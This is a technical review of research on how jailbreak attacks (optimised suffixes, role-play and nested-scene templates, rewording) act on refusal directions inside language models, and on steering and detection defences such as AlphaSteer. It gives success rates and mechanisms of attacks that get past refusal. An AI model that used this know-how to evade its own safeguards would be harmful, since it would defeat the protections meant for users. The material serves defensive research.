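Researchers studied the dimension of adversarial perturbations in image classifiers before they studied the dimension of refusal. These perturbations are small changes to an image that cause a wrong label. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for sets of perpendicular perturbations that each fool the classifier, and proved a limit on the size of such a set when the effect is linear. If a perturbation needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient g to succeed, then at most min(⌊1/α²⌋, d) perpendicular perturbations can succeed, where d is the input dimension. The limit holds because the squared cosines between g and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most one.

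In the example above, a perturbation of length 10 must lower the margin from 2 to 0, so α = 0.2 and the limit is 25. There are 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each do this, although the model has only one gradient. Finding many perpendicular attacks is therefore weak evidence that refusal depends on many mechanisms.

The choice of subspace matters just as much to the defender. After a reset along 24 of those 25 directions, 4% of g's squared length remains outside the reset subspace, and the last attack still works. But the average of the 25 attacks points exactly opposite to g, so a reset along that one direction stops them all. A defender who collects successful attacks may do better by resetting along their average than by blocking each one.

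Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a fully connected network and perturbations of length up to 5, they found 44 per image on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, had about 15 such perturbations, 2 of which also fooled a second network. For several kinds of model, the decision boundary was closest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones, as the linear calculation predicts.

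The analogy with language models is closest for a white-box attacker, because someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel independently.

### Where the linear model breaks

The calculation for random perturbations treats all directions alike, which does not hold for real prompts. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, using 200 randomly edited versions of each example. The edits, such as typos and changes of format, preserved the prompt's meaning. Format edits lowered accuracy by 17% to 26% on average, depending on the model, and text edits by 3% to 27%. These averages overstate the typical damage, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the edits lowered performance by more than 1%. Even so, they describe the damage as inconsistent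 with earlier theory, in which random perturbations of high-dimensional data do little harm.

They attribute the discrepancy to how few dimensions the models use. For each task, the models' features spanned only four or five principal components, the directions along which data vary most. In the running example, a random perturbation of length 10 confined to a five-dimensional subspace containing g has a typical effect of 10/√5, or about 4.5. That is more than twice the margin and almost 30 times the effect of a perturbation of the same length spread over all 4,096 dimensions.

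The guarantee for a reset is also weaker when inputs can move the activation further in some directions than in others. If 99% of g's squared length is inside the subspace, the part of g outside it has length 0.1. If inputs can move the activation by 30 along that part instead of 10, the effect that remains after the reset rises from 1 to 3 and the defence fails.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, for a large proportion of features, the average output over edited prompts differed from the output for the clean prompt. In a linear model, perturbations that average to zero would leave the average output unchanged. So the edits must push the model in a common direction, or the model's response must be nonlinear, or both.

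A rank-limited edit can correct a shift in activations that many perturbations share. In Qwen 8B, Zhou and colleagues computed the differences between activations on clean and edited prompts, found the main principal components of these differences, and corrected new activations along those directions. On four text-generation tasks, the correction recovered between 63% and 123% of the lost performance at the first layer (above 100% means better than on clean prompts). At layer 16 it recovered 56% to 80%, and at layer 32 it made performance worse. They present these results as preliminary. The correction depends on random prompt edits shifting activations in similar ways, and an adversary can look for edits that shift them differently.

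Formal guarantees were harder to obtain, even against random edits. For Qwen under format changes, the researchers could initially certify only 9% of examples, with up to 10% of the edited versions allowed to fail. A linear correction to the model's output scores raised the certified share to 56%.

Nonlinearity causes a different problem, because a gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one activation. Suppose the margin after a reset is

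m = 2 + y − max(0, z − 4)

where y lies inside the subspace, z lies outside, and both start at zero. The gradient there has no z component, so all of g is inside and the formula promises safety against any outside perturbation. Yet a perturbation of 7 along z brings the margin to −1.

A sound guarantee would use the largest outside gradient anywhere within distance ε of the reset activation. This gradient may be very large in language models, and Zhou and colleagues note that some functions inside them may have no such finite bound.

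The margin calculation also assumes that the attack affects the answer only through the edited activation. But an attack changes the activations of many tokens, and after an edit at one position, attention can bring in information from the other positions. Later layers can also restore a component that the edit removed.

Attackers who can only change the prompt cannot produce every δ. The embeddings that Saglam and Kalogerias optimised always stayed closest to the original tokens, so they lie between the vectors that text can produce. A worst-case bound over all directions can therefore be too pessimistic for text attacks. It can also be too optimistic, because nothing limits a prompt to moving the activation by 10, and a long role-play template might move it much further. The shifts that real attacks cause have to be measured.

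### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Fairness researchers have studied how to stop a system from using an attribute such as gender by removing it from the system's activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call activations linearly guarded against a concept if no linear predictor using them does better than always making the same guess. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. For two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests, a rank-one edit is enough, because removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two averages equal.

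Their method, LEACE, achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out whatever separates the class averages, and reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class concept.

Belrose and colleagues tested how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by erasing this information at every layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same dimension left the error at 0.69. As in the margin calculation, the choice of which subspace to remove can matter far more than its dimension.

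The edits were fitted one layer at a time, starting from the first, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers. A set of edits fitted to the unmodified model might therefore not fully erase the concept. A defender who resets a refusal subspace at several layers would likewise have to re-estimate the subspace after each edit.

A detector can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when their averages are equal. Suppose harmless requests always score 0 along some direction, while harmful ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are zero, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would catch 90% of the harmful requests without a false alarm. The theorem allows this because it concerns predictors' convex losses, such as the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train probes, which penalise the rare large error heavily. *Erasing the Wrong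 Thing* similarly argues that a linear score can remain informative for ranking when the averages are equal.

Averages over a dataset can also hide differences within groups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that the language model BERT produced for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, but a classifier that predicted people's professions was still correct at different rates for men and women in the same profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

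The most serious limitation for a defence inside a language model is that the layers after the edit are nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) illustrates the problem with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Clusters in diagonally opposite quadrants belong to the same class, so the two classes have the same average and a straight line cannot separate them. But a classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant, which determines the class.

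Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the same kind of biographies, after erasing gender with another linear method. Linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common one. Classifiers with four to eight outputs, built to leak gender, recovered it almost perfectly. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a classifier with only two outputs reveal no more about gender than the erased activations do. Ordinary two-way profession classifiers, which were not trained to leak gender, revealed much less about it than classifiers built to do so.

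Each feed-forward network in a language model has thousands of nonlinear units, so the parts of an attack that survive a reset can affect refusal even when a linear probe can't detect them. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so thoroughly that nonlinear functions can't recover it is intractable without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data are generated, because activations could in the worst case encode the concept cryptographically.

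### Do impossibility results for continuous defences apply?

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on wrappers, functions that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces, and that a harm score varies continuously over it, with some prompts below a safety threshold and some above. Under these assumptions, no continuous wrapper can both leave all safe prompts unchanged and bring every prompt below the threshold.

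The proof uses the fact that prompts at the edge of the safe region are limits of safe prompts. A continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must therefore leave these unchanged too. Their harm score equals the threshold, so the wrapper's output for them is not below it.

The argument doesn't depend on the input being text, so it would also hold for a function that edits activations, if that function met the same conditions. Activation space is connected, and a refusal score computed by the later layers varies continuously over it, so these two assumptions fit activations better than prompts, which are discrete. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the edit.

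| Defence | Continuous? | Leaves safe inputs unchanged? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector | yes | no | only in a relaxed form |
| Reset on every input | yes | no | only in a relaxed form |
| Steering that a detector switches on at a threshold | no | mostly | no |
| Steering in proportion to a detector's output | yes | approximately | in a relaxed form |
| Detector that blocks the request | not an edit to activations | not applicable | no |
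| Low-rank weight edit or adversarial training | changes the model itself | not applicable | no |

In the relaxed form, the defence may change the harm score of safe inputs by up to t. Bhatt and colleagues proved that at least one input at the edge then ends up no more than t below the threshold. As in the margin calculation, a fixed steering vector protects against attacks only by also changing the scores of harmless requests.

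The theorem also guarantees less than its name may suggest. The input that the defence fails to improve is exactly at the threshold, where the model's answer may be innocuous. To show that clearly unsafe inputs remain, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that harm rises more steeply near the threshold than the defence can reduce it.

Their experiments add little support for that stronger result. They arranged prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirect the request for unsafe content was and how strongly it invoked authority. The main comparison used a wrapper that changes nothing, so every unsafe cell stayed unsafe by definition. With a wrapper that did move prompts, the theory predicted that 3 of the 82 filled cells would stay unsafe. All 3 did, but so did 65 others. Discontinuous wrappers, which the theorem does not cover, did better the further they moved prompts, and those that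 moved them furthest left no unsafe cells.

The proof does not depend on the edit's rank. A continuous edit that acts on all 4,096 dimensions and leaves safe inputs unchanged has the same gap at the edge as one that acts on a single direction, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer high-rank edits. The argument for them is that a larger subspace can contain more of the gradient if the defender chooses the added directions well.

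## Do adversarial prompts act inside the refusal subspace or outside it?

Optimised suffixes act largely inside the refusal subspace. The further a suffix pushes the activation against the refusal direction, the more often it succeeds. The evidence on other attack families is mixed. Most of them also reduce activation along the refusal direction, but the size of the reduction poorly predicts which families succeed, and some attacks work while parts of the model still promote refusal.

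### Attacks that suppress the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix that bypasses refusal in Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions under three conditions: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. In each condition, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Appending text therefore does not by itself explain the drop.

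Arditi and colleagues also looked for the source of the drop along the refusal direction. Each attention layer has several heads, which process earlier tokens separately. They projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix added, these heads contributed much less along that direction, and their attention shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This shift seems to be how the suffix works, at least in this one small model.

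Coalson and Hong measured six attack families on undefended models: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written templates, persuasive rewording (PAP) and reversed word order (FlipAttack). In most cases, all six lowered the cosine similarity with the refusal direction, by up to 83% on average. These averages combine successful and failed attacks, and some of the attacks rarely worked, so the averages cannot show how large a drop an attack needs to succeed. AutoDAN got harmful answers to 81% of requests from Gemma 2 9B, but only 3% from Llama-2 7B and none from Llama-3 8B.

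Cosine similarity also depends on both the part of a perturbation inside the subspace and the part outside it. Suppose the refusal direction is the first axis and a plain request has the activation (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with that axis. An attack that adds (0, 0, 12) leaves the refusal component at 3 but increases the length to 13, so the cosine falls to 0.23. By this measure the attack suppresses refusal, although it acts entirely outside the subspace.

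Such a drop could still affect the model's behaviour. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard size before it enters a layer, so later layers would receive a refusal component less than half as strong. A defence that reset the component to 3 would change nothing, because it would already be 3.

### Measuring both parts of the shift

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the inside and outside parts separately. They wanted to know why a suffix optimised for one request often works on others. For each request, let a be the activation at the end of the plain instruction and δ the change that the suffix causes there. With r as the difference-in-means vector and u as the same vector scaled to length one, they defined three quantities:

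refusal connectivity = rᵀa

suffix push = −rᵀδ

orthogonal shift = ‖(I − uuᵀ)δ‖

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction. The push is how far the suffix moves the activation against that direction, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the change. For k = 1, the push and the orthogonal shift measure the parts of δ inside and outside the refusal subspace, up to a scale factor.

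The researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests they had not optimised it for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human checker's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

They then fitted logistic regressions to predict which pairs would succeed, with a separate baseline for each request and each suffix. They scaled every quantity to a standard deviation of one, so increasing a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β, where β is its coefficient. For example, a coefficient of 2.59 means that the odds increase by a factor of about 13. The table gives the coefficients from regressions on each quantity alone and on all three together. An asterisk marks coefficients that were not statistically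 significant.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |

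The push predicted success in all four models, whether or not the regression included the other quantities, and it was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. The orthogonal shift looked important on its own in three models, but with all three quantities in the regression, its coefficient shrank in those models and became negative in Llama-2. In Vicuna, it went from near zero to clearly negative. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably also tend to move the activation a long way in other directions, so the orthogonal shift by itself partly reflects the push.

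Refusal connectivity has the opposite pattern, which fits the margin calculation. The component of the attacked activation along r equals the connectivity minus the push. For a given push, a request with higher connectivity therefore keeps a larger refusal component after the attack, and the attack is less likely to succeed.

These results favour the view that adversarial prompts act inside the refusal subspace, but the comparison is uneven. The push measures movement along a single direction that researchers chose because it controls refusal, while the orthogonal shift combines movement in thousands of other directions into one length. If one of those directions also affects refusal, most long orthogonal shifts will involve little movement along it, and the regression will average them with the few that involve more. A small coefficient therefore shows that moving far outside the subspace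 is not enough to make an attack work, but a particular outside direction could still matter.

The coefficients also don't show what share of the shift lies inside the subspace, because one standard deviation of push could be a much shorter distance than one standard deviation of orthogonal shift. An attack could have most of its squared length outside the subspace and still succeed because of the small part inside.

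The three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen, 59% in Llama-2 and 50% in Vicuna, but only 19% in Llama 3.2. Adding the separate baselines for requests and suffixes raised the Llama 3.2 figure to 66%, so some requests and suffixes in that model differ in ways that the three quantities don't capture. Similarity of meaning between requests is unlikely to be the main missing factor, because it explained less than 5% of the variation in every model.

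The effect of the orthogonal shift may also depend on the push. In Qwen, the interaction term implies that a longer orthogonal shift helped suffixes with a weak push and hurt those with a strong one. In Llama-2, the pattern was reversed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues caution against reading much into the signs of these terms, which were mostly small, but in Qwen this interaction was larger than the main effect of the orthogonal shift.

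They also changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour one part of the shift or the other. A mild preference for either part raised success somewhat, and a strong preference lowered it. This is only slight evidence that both parts can contribute, because success rates stayed below 3% throughout and the test of the orthogonal shift used a twentieth as many pairs as the test of the push.

### Similarities and differences between families

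All of those suffixes came from one search method. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play personas, style restrictions, few-shot prompts and optimised suffixes. They used 352 harmful requests and four models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). For each type that worked well on a model, they averaged δ over the requests at a middle layer and called the result a jailbreak vector.

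The individual activation shifts clustered by prompt type. However, the jailbreak vectors were still partly similar to one another, with pairwise cosines that were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

The researchers then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type from the activations at every token. Averaged over all tested types, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%. The vector from optimised suffixes, which contain no readable text, reduced the rate to zero in all three models for which the researchers had built one.

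The direction in which the activation moves seems to matter more than how far it moves. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector of the same length. The steered activation would then be as far from the plain request's activation as it was before steering, but the attack would usually fail.

The experiment does not establish that the attacks share one mechanism. If a jailbreak vector points partly against the refusal direction, subtracting it adds some of that direction. By the margin calculation, that could stop even an attack that worked entirely outside the subspace. The test set also contained only successful jailbreaks, so the experiment did not test whether the same subtraction would make the models refuse harmless requests.

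The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Adding a jailbreak vector to the activations on plain harmful requests produced harmful answers in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The average shift for each jailbreak type therefore accounts for much of that type's effect, but the effect may come from the part of the shift inside the refusal subspace, the part outside it, or both.

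To test whether jailbreaks act inside the refusal subspace, the researchers built a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewordings of them. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless questions, so it also works as a refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks substantially lowered the cosine similarity between activations and this direction in most models, but much less in MPT 7B.

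Larger drops did not consistently go with higher success rates. Two prompt types that place the request among unrelated writing tasks caused the largest drops, but in Vicuna 13B one succeeded 79% of the time and the other only 33%. In Qwen, a villain role-play caused a smaller drop and succeeded 97% of the time. The measure may partly explain this, because unrelated tasks add content to the activation, which can lower the cosine without reducing the refusal component. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest two other explanations: a model may recognise harm without triggering refusal, or its training to follow instructions may override refusal.

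Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested more directly whether the same features predict success in different attack families. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to predict whether an attempt would succeed from activations at the last token of the prompt.

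When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, each time training probes on nine and testing them on the remaining one. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Nonlinear probes had the same difficulty. Probes for Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training, were the exception and transferred consistently better.

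They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Probe accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a probe can fail on a new family of attacks even when its direction is right. For example, known attacks might score above 0 when they succeed and below 0 when they fail, while a new family scores 3 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. The probe would then predict success every time, and if only a fifth of the attempts succeeded, it would be right 20% of the time. Its direction would still separate successes from failures perfectly, so raising the threshold to 2 would fix it. Measuring how well the probe ranks successes above failures would distinguish this kind of shift from a change in the relevant features.

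The probes also predict whether an adversarial prompt will succeed, across all kinds of prompts, which is a different task from measuring refusal. They may learn the wording typical of effective templates, which would not carry over to a new family of prompts even if every family worked by suppressing the refusal direction. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

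They then used the probes to change activations on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, choosing settings that preserved the model's general ability. Shifts guided by one of the nonlinear probes, a small feed-forward network, raised and lowered the rate of harmful answers more than shifts guided by linear probes did. The features they had found therefore affect the model's behaviour. But because the requests contained no jailbreaks, the result does not show that such shifts would stop an attack the probe was not trained on.

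The more effective probe was nonlinear, with one hidden layer of eight units, so its output depends on the activation only through eight weighted sums. Its gradient can point in different directions for different activations, but it always lies in the span of the same eight vectors. The nonlinear probe steered better than the linear one, which counts against using one fixed direction for every prompt but is still compatible with a small subspace.

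### Refusal signals that remain during an attack

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied individual components of five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attacks. They scored each component by how much its output favoured a refusal word over a word of agreement, such as "Sorry" over "Sure" in Llama-2 7B. One attention head contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and another to agreeing to harmless ones. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its average on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

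| Prompts given to Llama-2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless requests | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| CodeChameleon (request in code form) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewording and nested tasks) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

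He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens agreement components. Their figures for GCG and PAIR do not fit the claim about refusal, since the refusal head stayed at full strength while the agreement head became almost as active as on harmless requests. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head but barely activated the agreement head. Under these two attacks, the feed-forward network at layer 22 still favoured refusal, whereas under most of the other attacks it behaved much as it does on harmless requests.

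The result for GCG seems to contradict the experiment on Qwen 1.8B, in which the suffix suppressed the output of the main refusal heads. However, the two studies used different models and measures. Arditi and colleagues projected the outputs of eight heads onto the refusal direction, while the table reports one head's effect on the choice between two words.

The findings could also hold together in the same model. Both heads in the table affect the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure". If one head adds 1 towards refusal and the other adds 1 towards agreement, the total is zero, even though the refusal head is still fully active. A researcher who measured only the sum in the residual stream would report that the attack had suppressed refusal. So an intact refusal component does not prove that the attack acts outside the refusal subspace, because another component may be cancelling it along the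 same direction.

The result also depends on which layer and token position are measured. Probes in Llama-2 7B classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as safe in early layers but as harmful by the last ones. With some successful prompts, the model began by refusing and then gave the harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong for the first few words and faded as the answer went on. A measurement at the last token of the prompt would show refusal intact and miss its later collapse. In other cases, the model may recognise harm again only during the answer.

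He et al. also compared the probes' estimate that a prompt was safe with the combined change in the two heads. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the model. Squared, these figures mean that the change in the heads accounts for 41% to 62% of the variation in the probes' estimates. The rest could come from effects elsewhere in the network or from noise.

### Does suppressing the direction cause the attack to succeed?

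When an attack succeeds and the refusal component is weaker, the weakening may be the only cause of the success, one of several causes, or a side effect of an earlier change that leads to compliance through a different mechanism.

The attention shift in Qwen 1.8B shows why these are hard to tell apart. When heads stop attending to the harmful instruction, the refusal component falls, but later layers also lose other information about the request. Either loss could make the model comply. Although the attention shift comes first, the fall in the refusal component isn't necessarily a side effect, because the shift may cause compliance by lowering that component.

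Two experiments would help to separate these possibilities. Start from the activation a on the plain request and add only one part of the attack's shift at a time:

a + QQᵀδ and a + (I − QQᵀ)δ

The activation a + QQᵀδ has the weakened refusal component of the attacked request but is otherwise unchanged. The activation a + (I − QQᵀ)δ keeps the refusal component of the plain request and takes everything else from the attack. If the plain request leads to refusal and the full attack succeeds, there are four possible results:

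| With the inside part only | With the outside part only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| complies | refuses | The inside part causes the success |
| refuses | complies | Suppression is a side effect |
| refuses | refuses | The attack needs both parts |
| complies | complies | Either part is enough |

The experimenter would have to control the refusal component at later layers too. Otherwise, they would wrongly attribute effects that pass through the refusal direction at those layers to the outside part. The result would also depend on the choice of Q, because any refusal direction missing from Q counts as outside.

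Directional ablation comes close to an experiment that changes activations only inside the refusal subspace. When Coalson and Hong ablated one direction on plain harmful requests, four models gave harmful answers to most of them. Removing the refusal component is therefore often enough to produce compliance, so its suppression is unlikely to be usually just a side effect of an attack. But ablation removes the component completely, at every layer and token, and few prompts are likely to do the same. An attack that only weakens the component might also need to change activations outside the subspace.

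Adding a jailbreak vector changes the model's activations both inside and outside the refusal subspace, and a shift guided by a probe generally does too, so neither method can show what the outside change does alone. Resetting the refusal component during an attack comes closer, because it undoes the change inside the subspace and leaves the outside change in place. If the model then refuses, the outside change was not enough for the attack to succeed. If the model still complies, either the outside change was enough or the reset did not fully restore refusal.

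## Do steering defences and linear detectors hold against attacks they were not fitted to?

Adding a refusal vector to the model's activations on every prompt can stop nearly all attacks, including types not used to compute the vector, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Practical defences therefore steer only when a prompt looks harmful. New attacks get past these defences mainly because the prompt isn't recognised as harmful, and linear detectors that do no steering fail in the same way.

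### Fixed and conditional steering

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested several steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers applied seven attack methods to 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to classify each response as refusal or compliance. Fixed steering adds λr to every activation at the chosen layers, where r is a refusal vector and λ sets the strength. To compute r, they took 720 plainly worded harmful requests and subtracted the mean activation for those the model answered from the mean activation for those it refused.

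With this vector, Llama and Qwen refused every attack prompt, and Gemma refused all except 4% of those from one method. This fits the margin calculation, in which a strong enough push along one direction can outweigh any changes an attack makes outside the refusal subspace.

The defence severely impaired the models on harmless tasks. On XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones, Llama's compliance rate fell from 92.4% to 4.0% and Gemma's from 82.0% to 6.0%. Qwen still answered 71.6% of these questions, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 96% to 1%. Models this badly damaged may produce nonsense under attack. GPT-4o could label each answer only as a refusal or a jailbreak, so some of the recorded refusals may have been incoherent text.

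Conditional steering tries to avoid this damage by adding the vector only when a score s(x) passes a threshold τ:

x′ = x + λr if s(x) > τ, and x′ = x otherwise

CAST, an earlier method that Sheng and colleagues used as a baseline, scores a prompt by how closely its activation resembles those of known harmful prompts. It raised the average refusal rate to between 67% and 81%, depending on the model. However, all three models failed every problem in two mathematics tests when using CAST, apparently because it classed the problems as malicious. Qwen refused 25% of prompts that used AIM, a template that tells the model to disregard ethics, both with CAST and without a defence.

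Sheng and colleagues set up this baseline themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better. But if the rule fired on mathematics and not on AIM, the mathematics problems must have had higher harm scores than the AIM prompts, so no threshold could have corrected both errors.

### The null-space constraint

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off rule with a matrix Δ that computes a steering vector from each activation:

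x′ = x + λΔx

The vector Δx should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones. To keep Δx small for harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues collected activations from 14,000 of them as the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of directions perpendicular to all of these activations. With 14,000 activations in about 4,000 dimensions, there is usually no such direction, so the team instead used directions along which harmless activations have very small components. These are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues.

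Let P be the projector onto those directions. Sheng and colleagues set Δ = MP, which makes Δx nearly zero for activations like those in H. They then chose M by regression on the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, the columns of a second matrix G, to minimise

‖MPG − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

where every column of R is the refusal vector r, and the term with α discourages large entries.

Because the columns of R are identical, the solution has a simple form:

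Δ = rwᵀ, so that x′ = x + λ(wᵀx)r

AlphaSteer therefore always steers along r, by an amount that depends on the scalar wᵀx. In effect, it attaches a linear detector to a fixed refusal vector. On the fitting data, the detector outputs values near 0 for harmless prompts and near 1 for harmful ones.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and harmless ones vary only along the first two, so the third axis is the null space. If the harmful prompts used for fitting all have a third coordinate of 2, w is about (0, 0, 0.5) and these prompts receive the full steering vector. An unseen attack with a third coordinate of 0.4 receives only a fifth of it, whatever its other two coordinates are. If an attack's third coordinate is negative, the defence steers the model away from refusal.

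In tests by Sheng and colleagues, AlphaSteer raised average refusal rates from roughly 50% to 92% in Llama, from roughly 21% to 97% in Qwen and from roughly 25% to 98% in Gemma. Average scores on the harmless benchmarks stayed within two points of the undefended models' scores. Its weakest result was on cipher attacks in Llama, where the model refused 63% of prompts with AlphaSteer and all of them with the fixed vector. The detector probably responded too weakly to encoded text.

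The 2,000 harmful prompts included 1,000 from a large jailbreak collection. Sheng and colleagues removed those that resembled the test attacks, but the detector was still fitted to many kinds of jailbreak. Fitting it to one family of jailbreaks and testing it on others would be a stricter test.

### Leaving attack families out

Chen and colleagues ran this test on Mistral 7B. They fitted AlphaSteer to GCG prompts, then added AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and finally the remaining three families. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores, which rate how harmful answers are from 0% to 100%.

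| AlphaSteer fitted to | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

When fitted to GCG alone, the defence lowered the mean score on the other five families from 59.0% to 32.3%. Fitting it to all six lowered that mean to 5.4%, so the detector fitted only to GCG's optimised suffixes achieved about half of that reduction. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that jailbreak vectors from different families are similar but not identical.

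Fitting to more types of attack helped surprisingly little against the others. The mean score on PAIR, TAP and few-shot attacks was 32.8% after fitting to GCG, 30.8% after adding AutoDAN and 29.6% after adding GPTFuzz. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz both produce long templates, yet adding AutoDAN lowered the score on GPTFuzz by less than three points, and adding GPTFuzz itself lowered it by another 20. The experiment doesn't test whether fitting to PAIR would protect against TAP, the other rewriting attack, because it added both in the same step.

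The last row also helps explain why the defence failed on unseen families. If r was the same in every fit, only w changed between rows. In that case, steering along r was enough to bring all six families down to between 2% and 8%, and unseen families scored high because the detector missed them. Chen and colleagues tested one model and one order of adding families, and they ran the comparison to motivate a competing method.

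### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Their method takes the activations from plainly worded harmful requests that the model refuses and, without using any jailbreak prompts, shifts them to where jailbreaks might move them.

To find such places, Chen and colleagues look for 512 vectors that, when added at one layer, each cause a large change several layers later that is consistent across prompts. A penalty keeps the vectors nearly perpendicular to one another. Many of the vectors produce harmful answers, although the search does not select for them. For a typical harmful prompt, 148 of the 512 did so in Llama 3 8B, 185 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 267 in Mistral 7B.

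They also adjust the length of each added vector. When the vector is very short, later activations change almost in proportion to its length and the model still refuses, while a very long vector makes the output meaningless. They choose lengths at which the actual change differs from the proportional prediction by 50% to 75%.

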